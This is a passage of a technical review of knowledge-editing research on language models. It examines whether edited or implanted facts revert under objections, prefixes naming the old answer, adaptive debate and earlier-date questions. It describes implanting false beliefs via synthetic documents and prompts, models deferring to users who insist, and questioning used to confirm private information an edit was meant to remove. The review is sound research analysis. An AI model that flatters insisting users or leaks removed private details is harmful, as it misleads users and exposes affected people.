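Performance fell for every method on Llama2-7B, which suggests that the cause is the model rather than the edits. The methods store the new answer in very different ways, so it would be a coincidence if they all stored it badly in the same model. Deference is a simpler explanation, because a model that gives in whenever a user insists will abandon an answer stored by a rank-one weight change as readily as one given in the prompt. Deference may also have affected the results of the scripted-doubt experiment, which relied mainly on Llama 2 models.

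The comparison between models is imperfect because each had its own set of errors. An error may be a confident misconception or little more than a guess, and a model with more guesses among its errors should be easier to correct permanently. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how confident the models were in their original answers.

For GRACE there is a more mechanical explanation. A message that begins with an objection and ends with a yes-or-no question differs a lot from the original question, so its activation may fall outside the stored radius and fail to trigger the edit. The unedited model, which had the fact wrong from the start, would then answer. In that case the "No" comes from the model's old state, but only because GRACE never removed it.

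### What "Yes" and "No" measure

A "Yes" is hard to interpret because some models agree with most things they are asked. Suppose that, after the objection, an edited model answers "Yes" to the new answer for 90% of facts. If it also answers "Yes" for 85% of facts when the question names the original answer, it barely distinguishes between the two, and the 90% reflects a habit of agreeing. If it answers "Yes" to the original for only 10%, it clearly favours the new answer. HalluEditBench already contains questions that name the original answer ("Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?"), but it uses them without an objection, to test whether edits generalise. Asking them after the same objection would supply the missing control.

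Failed edits also complicate the scoring. Suppose the edited model still answers "Pierrepont Hill", and the tester replies that this is wrong and asks about El Cerro del Aripo. If the model says "Yes", it abandons its own answer for the one the tester named, yet the benchmark counts this as standing firm. Such cases could be common, because the procedure doesn't restrict the later rounds to edits that worked, and after one form of finetuning, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B answered only about 60% of the questions correctly.

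A "No" has a different limitation: it doesn't include an alternative answer. The model may have returned to Pierrepont Hill, may now favour some third peak, or may have no view and be agreeing that it was wrong. A study of reversion needs to distinguish these cases, and could do so with little extra work by following each "No" with an open question ("Then what is it?").

The ten rounds are also not ten independent pieces of evidence. If the model can see the earlier exchanges, it may repeat its previous answers, whether "Yes" or "No". The flat curves for ROME and MEMIT may therefore reflect either a firm edit or this repetition. The first round avoids this problem, but the benchmark compares it with a starting score from an open question, so a change between the two may be due as much to the switch to yes-or-no answers as to the objection.

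An edit that withstands doubt isn't always a good one either. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated questions, for which the edited answer is wrong. For example, a model edited to answer "English" when asked what someone's language is should not also answer "English" when asked what it isn't. The study concludes that much of the apparent success of locate-then-edit methods comes from shortcuts that push the model towards the new answer regardless of what the question means. Such an edit might resist an objection for the same reason that it ignores a "not". It would score well for robustness, and the original answer would be hard to recover through questioning, but neither result would show that the model had learned the new fact.

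### Newer models

Repeats of these tests on newer models are hard to find. Scialanga and colleagues (2025) and Cao and colleagues (2026) both used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023. The newest models in the experiments described here are Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B version 0.3, both from 2024, and the ROME and MEMIT edits held on those two.

Extrapolating from that would be risky. Unedited models released since then still differ widely in how readily they back down when challenged, so an edit that survives "your answer is wrong" in one current model could easily fail in another, for reasons that have little to do with the editing method. The published results can't establish how often the original answer would replace the edited one, because HalluEditBench has no prompts that ask for the replacement and half the prompts in the scripted-doubt experiment supply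 it.

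## Experiments with questions that name the old answer

The scripted apology in the doubt experiments both named the original answer and argued for it, but naming it may be enough. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama3-8B-Instruct to complete "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. The edit worked on that prompt, but when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in front of it, the model answered Joe Biden, although nobody had doubted or contradicted the new answer. They call an edit "superficial" when the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the original after such a prefix.

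### Three prefixes and seven editors

The researchers used three kinds of prefix:

- A Wikipedia summary of the original answer, at most three sentences long. If the edit moves the headquarters of CTV, a Canadian television network, from Toronto to London, the prefix describes Toronto.
- The original answer repeated, such as "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by".
- A yes-or-no question, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

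They tested seven editors on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all but MEND on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. PMET and r-ROME, which are new here, are locate-then-edit methods. The table shows how often the original answer came back on Llama3-8B with facts from CounterFact.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |
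| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| r-ROME | 55% | 64% | 40% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

Without a prefix, the models edited with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit preferred the new answer to the original for every one of these facts, so the prefix must have caused the change. The prefix does not fully explain the highest rate in the study, 89%, which was for finetuned Llama3-8B on zsRE facts with the answer repeated. This model preferred the new answer on only 74% of the prompts without a prefix, so some of those edits had never worked.

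Xie and colleagues calculated the rates only on cases where the original answer had come back under at least one editor, so the rates don't estimate how often edits fail overall. They started with facts the unedited model answered correctly, edited them with ROME, added the prefixes, and kept only the cases where the original answer came back. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results. For example, if they had tried 1,000 facts, they might have kept 100 that reverted under at least one of these editors. If 55 of those reverted under ROME, its rate in the table would be 55%, but its rate over all 1,000 facts would be 5.5%. They report the number of cases kept (1,011 from CounterFact and 469 from zsRE) but not the number tried.

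This selection most directly inflates the rates of the three editors that supplied the cases. Even so, AlphaEdit and PMET, which supplied none, did worse than all three with the Wikipedia summaries.

The selection of cases also allows a rough check on whether the same question works across editors. Every case kept had reverted under at least one of ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and the three editors' reversion rates for questions add up to 109%. If the final tests repeated the original edits exactly, at most about 9% of these cases reverted under more than one editor, so the same question usually brought back the old answer after one editor's change but not after the other two. Whether naming the old answer brought it back therefore also depended on the details of the edit.

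### What happens inside the network

To find where the original answer comes from, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the prefix, then copied individual internal states from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Each state is a vector that the network keeps for one token, and every layer adds to it.

In the earlier layers, copying the states at the last token of the subject's name made the new answer less likely. In the later layers, copying the states at the last token of the prompt made the original answer more likely than the new one. Part of this second result is unavoidable, because the final vector at that position determines the next word, so copying it must reproduce the answer from the other run. The depth at which the switch begins is the informative part.

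The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into word probabilities as if it were the network's final output. At the subject's name, in roughly layers 5 to 15 of Llama3-8B, the prefix lowered the probability of the new answer. But the original answer still ranked below it, so the prefix had weakened the edit there without restoring the old fact. Based on the ROME formula, this may be because text before the subject can change the current key, and the size of the correction ROME adds depends on how well that key matches k*, the key used for the edit.

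The original answer appeared later, through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. When the researchers set the output of certain late attention layers to zero, the original answer no longer overtook the new one in the copying test. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and some of the late heads strongly favoured the original answer. Removing these heads from Llama3-8B after ROME edits lowered the original answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. Some drop was to be expected, since the researchers picked the heads for favouring the original answer. Even with the heads removed, the original answer remained more likely than the new one in all six combinations of model and editor that they tested.

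Xie and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to split each head's output into a weighted sum of fixed directions. In one head in the last layer of Llama3-8B, the most influential 10% of directions together had the original answer among their top five words for 73.5% of facts, and the new answer for 1.5%. They conclude that such heads and directions "encapsulate the original knowledge".

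However, the prompts in all these runs contained the original answer, so a head that copies "Apple" would produce the same readings as a head that recalls where Tim Cook works. The researchers also found active late heads in models trained to forget facts, where the attack suffixes need not contain the answer. That makes copying less likely, but they had optimised each suffix to produce the forgotten answer and tested only 50 examples. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) also notes that the account doesn't explain how an edit suppresses the original answer on ordinary prompts.

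### Naming a wrong answer

Language models tend to repeat words from the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment and found it in all five unedited models they tested. Even a random word such as "Promotion" became more likely as the answer when it was placed before a question about the colour of mangoes. Such words typically had a probability between 0.001% and 0.1% before they were added to the prompt, and adding them could make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

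A small set of attention heads accounts for much of this effect. For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The average rank of the named wrong capital among possible next words then fell from about 38 to about 1,290, close to its rank when the prompt didn't mention it. The late heads in the superficial-editing study may play the same role. One could test this by naming Microsoft instead of Apple before the prompt about Tim Cook and checking whether the same heads then make Microsoft a more likely answer.

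Xie and colleagues report no comparison between the original answer and an equally plausible wrong one, either for the attention heads or for the models' replies. Their reversion rates therefore show that naming the original answer can make a model give it instead of the new one, but not that the model remembered the original.

A tenfold or hundredfold increase doesn't obviously explain the reversions, though. A hundredfold increase from 0.1% only reaches 10%, far below the 57% that the original answer averaged after the prefixes. Either the edits had left the original answer with a probability above 0.1%, or these prefixes have a stronger effect than a single stray word. The second is quite possible, because the prefixes repeat the answer many times, describe it at length or connect it directly to the subject.

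The closest evidence to the missing comparison comes from unedited models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put a false statement such as "Tokyo is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 55.3% for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 79.4% to 22.4% for the base version. Naming a wrong answer can therefore disrupt even facts that a model learned in its original training. However, the models' wrong answers didn't always repeat the false one, and a flat statement probably has more influence than a question. The influence of false statements grew slightly with size across the model families tested, so larger models are not clearly safer.

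For edited models, the comparison could detect a surviving memory even if naming an answer always has the same effect. Suppose an edit leaves BBC at 90%, Apple at 5% and Microsoft at 0.1%. If naming a company makes it 50 times more likely relative to BBC, Apple overtakes BBC but Microsoft doesn't, because the edit left Apple with a higher probability than Microsoft.

### Choosing between the old and new answers

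Gu and colleagues reduced the problem of repetition by naming both answers in the question. They asked the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, and it answered Aubert. They then edited the model to give the correct answer, John Russell Hind, and asked again with Aubert as option A and Hind as option B, requiring a letter as the reply. A second version added "I am uncertain / not sure" as option C. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where an edited model writes the new answer in free text but doesn't choose it from the options.

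The experiments tested AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, on 1,000 zsRE facts. Each figure in the last column below is a maximum, because some of the remaining replies may have been "uncertain".

| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Chooses the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | at most 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | at most 20.6% |
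| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | at most 58.1% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | at most 62.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that editors score well by "merely mimicking target outputs without structurally overwriting internal beliefs". On these averages, that describes RLEdit and UltraEdit much better than AlphaEdit, whose new answers did about as well in both formats. But the model's scores on general benchmarks fell as AlphaEdit's edits accumulated.

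The differences between the other two editors and the unedited model are too small to interpret with confidence. Both are below the unedited model in the study's text but slightly above it in these figures. In a separate check of the prompt's wording, the unedited model chose the new answer between 38% and 51% of the time, depending on the order of the options and whether "uncertain" was among them. That 13-point range is larger than RLEdit's 8-point lead.

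A model that chooses Aubert may still retain the old answer. Alternatively, the edit may not have carried over from free text to lettered options, in which case the model could be choosing almost at random. Adding a wrong third option would help to separate these explanations, but Gu and colleagues didn't do this. Their data contained a wrong third answer for every fact (Karl Ludwig Harding, for the asteroid), but they used these answers in background passages and as the targets of a second round of edits.

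When Gu and colleagues added a background passage supporting the original answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 5.9% of the time, down from 79.4%. The unedited model's rate fell from 33.7% to 14.0%. They infer that editing weakens the old fact in the model without properly replacing it, which leaves the model easily swayed by context. But a model can also pick Aubert by reading the passage. A passage supporting Harding reduced AlphaEdit's figure only to 53.6%, but this isn't a fair comparison because Harding was not among the options.

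True-or-false questions avoid copied answers because the reply contains neither the old answer nor the new one. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tested whether edited models accepted statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", where English is the new answer. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and CounterFact, nine editing methods produced the new answer in 65% to 93% of ordinary tests, but the edited models judged the matching statement true only 27% to 37% of the time. The study didn't test the original answer (French) or a wrong third language. Accepting "French" while rejecting "Italian" would be evidence of memory that copying couldn't explain.

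### Confirming an answer and discovering one

All the prompts that name the original answer require the questioner to have it already. Xie and colleagues took it from their dataset, and Gu and colleagues got it by asking the unedited model. Someone with only the edited model can test a suspected answer this way, but must get it from another source.

Trying every possible answer is a poor substitute for already suspecting the right one. As an invented example, suppose that an edited model switches to the original answer 60% of the time when a question names it, and to any given wrong answer 10% of the time when a question names that instead. If a questioner thinks there is a 50% chance that the original answer was Toronto, and the model switches when asked about Toronto, that chance rises to 86%. Another questioner has no suspicion and tries 100 cities, one of which is the original answer.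 On average, the model will also switch to about ten wrong cities, so each city it switches to has only about a 6% chance of being the original.

The same reply is strong evidence for the first questioner but weak evidence for the second, because the first began with outside information. The second could narrow the list by repeating the questions and comparing how often each city succeeds, but this works only if the original answer is on the list and succeeds more often than the wrong ones. Neither study measured that difference in success rates.

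Confirmation alone can still do harm when an edit was meant to remove private information. For example, someone who has narrowed a person's home address to two streets may only need the model to reliably confirm the right one.

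## Experiments with conversation and debate

In a live conversation, the questioner can adapt to the edited model's replies. This is closer to ordinary use than a fixed objection, and it may reveal weaknesses that no fixed wording would. The results are harder to interpret, though, because every conversation is different and the questioner may give away the original answer.

### Approaching an edit through related topics

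Ma and colleagues reasoned that changing one fact leaves related facts as they were, so a question about a related fact can bring the model's old knowledge into conflict with the edit. To test this, they took 50 facts that MEMIT had successfully edited in Llama-2-7B-chat and had GPT-4 chat with the edited model about each one for up to five rounds.

The instructions to GPT-4 use the example of an edit that turns Jordan from a basketball player into a baseball player. GPT-4 starts by asking what Jordan is famous for, which checks the edit without suggesting either sport. It then asks questions that should lead the model to Jordan, such as whether it has heard of the king of basketball. Finally, it asks whether Jordan was a basketball player or a baseball player. Human annotators then read each conversation and judged the outcome.

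One of the real edits made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a horror novel by Stephen King. GPT-4 questioned the edited model about Dawkins's profession. The model correctly answered that Dawkins is a biologist, but then gave confused answers about the novel and contradicted itself by naming King as the author. Dawkins's profession is a reason to doubt that he wrote *Misery*, but it doesn't identify King as the author. The model may have retained the original fact, inferred it from other information about the book, or guessed the best-known horror writer.

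The model reverted to the original answer in 19 of the 50 conversations (38%). In another 11, it took back the new answer without settling on the original. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the reversion rate is about 26% to 52%.

GPT-4's instructions told it not to suggest the original answer directly, but the answer still came up in the conversation. "The king of basketball" hints at it, and the last question names both answers. A model that is unsure by then can revert just by picking one of the two. It would help to know how many of the 19 reversions came before that question.

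Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that chatting about the subject doesn't by itself explain the 38%. They put a scripted chat about the subject, three to five turns long, before the direct question. After MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, the same model gave the new answer in 81.6% of replies and the original in 9.7%. After ROME edits, the figures were 56.7% and 20.0%. The live conversations used different facts, gave the model several chances to revert and offered both answers at the end, and any of these differences could have raised the rate.

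In the scripted chats, the new answer fell to 44.7% for MEMIT and 27.1% for ROME when the final question used a pronoun instead of the subject's name. The original answer rose only to 15.4% and 22.7%, so when the model dropped the new answer, it mostly gave something other than the original. This is probably because both editors attach the new answer to the subject's name, so a pronoun triggers it less reliably.

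### Implanting a whole story

Slocum and colleagues studied belief depth, the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from a model's original training. They expect a deeply held fact to affect the model's work on related tasks, survive scrutiny and challenge, and have internal representations like those of genuine knowledge. Only the tests of scrutiny and challenge resemble adversarial questioning.

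They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The facts fall into four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Facts | Example of the false version |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
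| After the cutoff | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The model has no original answer to recover for events that happened after its training data ended. Even before editing, it often favours the false versions, because the researchers chose surprising true events and wrote versions in which those events didn't happen.

Each false fact came with a detailed story. For example, Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but in the implanted version they approved it by 52% to 48% after unexpectedly high rural turnout, and a six-week abortion ban took effect immediately.

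The researchers implanted these stories through prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system messages meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the story into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as a subject whose object changes.

AlphaEdit was poorly suited to this task. A short claim such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the missing context makes the edit less precise, because the internal vector that AlphaEdit treats as the subject then also carries information about the rest of the sentence. Editing with more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently improve the results. AlphaEdit's poor results in this study therefore show little about how it handles the one-sentence facts it was designed for.

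### Scrutiny, critique and debate

To get a starting level for each method, Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about the facts without any pressure. They then tested the facts under three kinds of pressure:

- A system message told the model that it had just undergone finetuning on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles.
- The tester showed the model a text that agreed with the false fact and asked what was wrong with it.
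- Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns, with instructions to point out contradictions and convince the model that the fact was false.

Belief in prompted facts started high but fell substantially after the system message, and the models often abandoned these facts in debate. Belief in finetuned facts fell only slightly after the system message, and the models mostly kept these facts in debate. When asked to critique a text supporting the false fact, finetuned models usually failed to find the falsehood unless it was very implausible.

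The system message is close to a neutral challenge because it names no fact or answer. It could make a model reverse any answer it would otherwise give, but finetuned versions of the same model mostly kept their answers when given this message. The larger drop for prompted facts therefore probably reflects a real difference in how firmly the facts were established in the model.

On the Kansas fact, the finetuned model still gave the false result after the system message, that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model gave the true one, that voters had defeated it. The model edited with AlphaEdit also gave the true result, and used the amendment's real name, "Value Them Both", instead of the false story's "Value the Unborn". This may not be a reversion, because AlphaEdit implanted these facts so poorly that the model may have given the true result before the system message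 too.

When the tester asked the prompted model to find the error in its earlier answer, it generated the correct figure, that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. Neither the request nor the false story contained this figure, so it is better evidence of memory than the word "defeated", which a model could produce by reversing its answer. The memory's survival is unsurprising here because prompting leaves the weights unchanged, but a similar detail would be informative after a weight edit.

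The researchers score only replies that fit the false story or the true one and discard ambiguous ones, so the scores can hide some effects of pressure. In an invented example, a model gives 90 false replies and 10 true ones before a debate, then 45 false, 5 true and 50 ambiguous ones after it. Its score is 90% both times, although it gives half as many false replies after the debate. Reporting the ambiguous replies separately would show how often a model drops the false answer without returning to the true one.

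### Why implausible facts give way

Finetuned facts that contradict basic knowledge were the most fragile under pressure, and models also used them less often in practical tasks where nobody disputed them. One such false fact was that programmers customarily mark code with an "ignore below" comment. In ordinary questioning, the model answered in line with this fact 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

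Slocum and colleagues tried to predict from the unedited model which facts would take hold. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 were relatively poor predictors. The probability it gave to the false option in two-option questions was a better predictor, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. This fits the idea of a margin between the two answers, since a false answer that started further behind would have a smaller margin after the same amount of training.

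The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. The model had evidently kept some knowledge that contradicted the new law. It may have remembered the inverse square law directly, or it may have inferred from other physics that the new law was wrong.

In some cases, models also found more errors in a false answer when the tester attributed it to another model rather than to them. A questioner might use this to counter an edited model's tendency to defend its previous answer.

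Switching between answers like this doesn't prove that someone implanted one of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whether a belief varies with context probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it.

### What losing a debate shows

A model can lose a debate without recovering the original fact, because the opponent supplies reasons to change its answer and sometimes the answer itself. In the Kansas debates, the opponent mainly attacked the story's consistency, asking, for example, how such a narrow vote could have had such immediate legal effects. It never told the prompted model that the amendment had failed. But it did suggest that the model had the outcome wrong, which effectively gave away the original answer, since the amendment could only have passed or failed.

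Even so, the prompted model didn't return to that answer. By the end it had apologised and called its own account problematic, but it never said that voters had rejected the amendment. The finetuned model conceded that the result was complex and the electorate divided, but it continued to treat the amendment as passed. The debate weakened one model's support for the false story but didn't recover the original answer from either.

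The arguments were also poor evidence about the real vote. A narrow majority can change a constitution, so that objection would have given a well-informed model no reason to give up a true account. Nikeghbal and colleagues showed that persuasive text can also make unedited models abandon correct answers. To measure recovery, an experimenter would need to run the same debate about a true fact, with an opponent arguing just as hard against it, and count how often the model rejected the fact.

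Slocum and colleagues made a similar comparison with evidence instead of arguments. They gave a finetuned model a scripted web search result containing the full true account, and the model's belief in the false fact fell substantially. They then gave the unedited model a search result containing the false account. For most classes of fact, it moved towards the false version about as much as the finetuned model had moved towards the true one.

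If a surviving memory made the true account easier to accept, the finetuned model should have shifted more than the other model. Both shifted by similar amounts, which suggests that they were mainly learning from the text they were given. The test could still miss a weak memory, because a full and authoritative account may be so persuasive that a memory adds little.

Such evidence was also much more effective than argument. When a tester pointed out contradictory facts about the world, finetuned models mostly kept their false beliefs, often reconciling the two with vague appeals to nuance. Detailed accounts had a stronger effect, especially when they appeared as web search results. This is useful for correcting a model, but the most effective messages are the least informative about what it remembers, because they contain the answer.

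### Which kinds of persuasion work

Experiments on unedited models suggest that the order and style of the messages matter. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested seven persuasion techniques on nine models over three turns and found that the first turn had a large effect and often triggered the change of position. If edited models behave similarly, researchers should record the answer after every turn, because they can't tell from a final score alone whether the first objection or the later arguments caused the change.

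*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) compares persuasion strategies on models finetuned for its experiments. On yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 35% to 38% for robustness against the baseline messages, but about 22% against appeals to authority. GPT-4o-mini scored at least 97% against every strategy. Appeals to authority would therefore make Llama look much less certain of its facts but hardly affect GPT-4o-mini.

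On questions about medical research, the same finetuned Llama never scored above 20%, so persuasion could often move it away from correct answers. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments on belief depth, which used the same base model, implanted facts mostly survived debate. Synthetic documents may thus make a model hold a false fact more firmly than some of its genuine knowledge. The two studies used different questions, opponents and finetuning, so comparing them can't settle whether this is so.

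In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) edited models to reverse the recorded positions of American public figures, so that Kamala Harris, for example, opposed higher taxes on the wealthy. They used only positions the models could recall before the edit. They then challenged the edited models with a leading question, in this example by stating that Harris's support for such taxes was well documented and asking why the model was suggesting otherwise.

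A reply scored 0 if it didn't clearly state the new position, 1 if it stated the position without consistent evidence, and 2 if it also gave consistent evidence. The table shows average scores before and after the challenge. For the rows marked "with evidence", the researchers had the edited model invent evidence for the new position and then added that evidence to the edit.

| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after |
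|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning one layer | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| Finetuning one layer, with evidence | 1.90 | 0.67 | 1.90 | 0.65 |
| ROME, with evidence | 1.64 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 1.05 |

These averages put limits on the reversion rates but don't give them exactly. An average of 1.90 means that at least 95% of replies stated the new position, since no reply can score more than 2. An average of 0.67 means that at most 67% did, since every reply that stated it scored at least 1. The challenge therefore removed the new position from at least 28% of the replies of Llama finetuned with evidence. For ROME with evidence on Llama, the scores are consistent with anything from no loss to a large one, because the model may have kept the position but offered less support for it.

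When an edit included evidence, the model could use it to defend the edited fact. In one example, the edited Llama answered the challenge by citing a website it had made up. But the evidence didn't reliably protect the edit. When Mistral was edited by finetuning, the score after the challenge was almost the same with evidence (0.65) as without it (0.66).

ROME's small drop on Llama may be partly due to damage to the model's other knowledge. When asked about a figure's other positions, Llama scored 1.73 before editing and 0.08 after a ROME edit to one position. A model that has lost nearly everything else it knew about Harris's politics has less knowledge that conflicts with the new claim. The test also offers only two clear positions, support and opposition, and the message names the original one, so where the model gave way, it could have been deferring to the message or repeating it.

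### Resisting questions while the old fact remains

An edited model can keep giving its new answer through every challenge and still retain the original one. Slocum and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to treat 450°F instead of 350°F as the correct temperature for baking cakes. One of the model's reasoning traces described 350°F as the common advice, compared the two temperatures and settled on 450°F. A test that scores only the final answer would record no reversion, even though the original answer appears in the reasoning.

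The researchers told the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. They found almost no relationship between the length of the reasoning and belief in the false facts. Models changed sides during their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When they did, they usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

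*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives further reason to separate resistance from erasure. Sutradhar and Roger finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing each document's fact in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted the model to believe any fact placed there, including facts absent from its training.

They tested 25 such facts with two scripted rebuttals. The user first asked whether the model was sure and said reliable sources disagreed, then claimed to have checked authoritative references that stated the opposite. The trained model held on to the facts more often than the original Qwen3-8B given the same prompt, but less often than models finetuned on documents about each particular fact. It held on least often to egregious facts and events after the knowledge cutoff.

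A conversation counted as a success only if the model asserted the implanted fact at the start and after both rebuttals. A failure could therefore mean either that the fact was never implanted or that the model abandoned it when challenged. For example, a hypothetical model that accepts 60% of the facts and maintains 80% of those through both rebuttals would score 48%, the same as a model that accepts 96% and maintains half of them.

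The training didn't cover the 25 test facts, so it probably didn't erase the model's original answers about them. It mainly changed how the model treats claims in its prompt, and that was enough to make the model more resistant to rebuttal.

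## Experiments with earlier dates, roles and hypothetical settings

A questioner can also ask about a setting where the new answer may not apply, without disputing that answer or naming the original one. For example, Olivia Chow succeeded John Tory as mayor of Toronto in 2023. After an edit that updates this fact, a model should answer "Chow" when asked who the mayor is, but still answer "Tory" when asked who was mayor in 2020. Researchers have tested earlier dates far more thoroughly than roles or hypothetical settings. After most standard edits, asking about an earlier date does not reliably recover the original answer.

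### Updating a fact and losing its history

Yin, Jiang and colleagues built the ATOKE benchmark to test this in *History Matters* (2023). They took 8,820 chains of facts from YAGO, a knowledge base drawn largely from Wikipedia. Each chain lists successive answers to one question, such as who is president of the United States. For each chain, they found the latest answer that GPT-J could give and edited the model to give the next one. They included the dates in the text of the edit, then asked about both periods, sometimes by year ("from 2009 to 2017") and sometimes in relative terms ("in the previous term").

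| Editor | New answer for its own years | Old answer for its own years | Old answer, relative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| MEMIT | 99.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

GPT-J could give these old answers before the edits, so about 2% means it lost nearly all of them. When the researchers updated the same fact several times in a row, the final model gave only about 0.3% of the replaced answers, which included answers installed by earlier edits. They don't report what the models answered instead, but the models probably gave the new answer for every date.

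Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, found a similar loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though their results are harder to interpret. They edited the model with dated facts from 2024 and 2025, then asked it 111 questions about earlier years. It answered 46.0% correctly before editing, 25.2% after editing with MEMIT and 10.8% after editing with ROME. But ROME also lowered the score on the simplest questions about the new facts, from 11.3% to 2.9%, so ROME seems to have damaged the model's recall in general rather than replaced old answers with new ones.

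WISE, an editor that stores its changes in a side memory, left the historical score almost unchanged at 46.9%, but the model scored only 11.1% on the new facts. The edited model named Elon Musk as the world's richest person for five dates in 2024, although the correct answer changed four times between them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to later edits overwriting earlier ones. Since these edits had so little effect, the unedited model may well have answered Musk too.

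### How one edit can keep two answers

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, looked for the cause inside the network. They repeated the ROME study's tracing experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 500 dated questions, adding noise to either the subject's name or the date. The feed-forward blocks in layers 4 to 8 retrieve information about the subject at the last token of its name, and this information hardly depends on the date. Changing the date in a question left the states there with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Attention carries the date separately to the end of the prompt, where later layers combine it with the information about the subject. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) had already linked time-specific facts to particular attention heads.

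ROME and its relatives write the new answer at the subject's name. The network retrieves nearly the same state there for any date, so it gives the new answer for 2020 as well as for 2025. PRISM Edit writes at the same place but looks for a single vector that the later layers can read in two ways. Starting from the model's existing vector v₀, it searches for a change δ that minimises

L_new + 2L_old + 2L_undated + Ω(δ)

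and writes v* = v₀ + δ. L_new is the negative log-probability of the new answer when the question has a later date. L_old is the same quantity for the old answer and an earlier date, and L_undated is for the new answer when the question has no date. Ω(δ) limits side effects.

One test adds invented dates to CounterFact facts, so that a man is an architect "prior to 2027" and a journalist "from 2027 onward". The first number in each table cell is how often the model gave the new answer for the later date, and the second is how often it gave the old answer for the earlier date. METO, Yin and colleagues' own remedy, edits both answers into the model with their dates and also trains it to state those dates.

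| Editor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% / 16.2% | 0.8% / 28.0% | 1.1% / 48.7% |
| ROME | 87.4% / 1.8% | 5.7% / 91.8% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 90.6% / 3.5% | 80.5% / 81.0% | 47.3% / 60.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.4% / 1.5% | 99.9% / 99.9% | 64.5% / 80.6% |
| METO | 48.4% / 50.3% | 82.5% / 84.4% | 59.4% / 72.3% |
| PRISM Edit | 87.5% / 96.1% | 99.3% / 99.7% | 86.4% / 95.5% |

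These figures don't measure recovery, because the edits inserted the old answers as well as the new ones. PRISM Edit optimises for both answers, and the researchers gave ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit the old and new facts as two separate edits. In their test on real changes, such as a new officeholder or employer, the unedited Llama gave the old answer for 15.7% of the facts when asked about the earlier date. The model edited with PRISM Edit gave it for 60.8%. For at least 45% of the facts, then, the edit added an old answer that the model had not given before.

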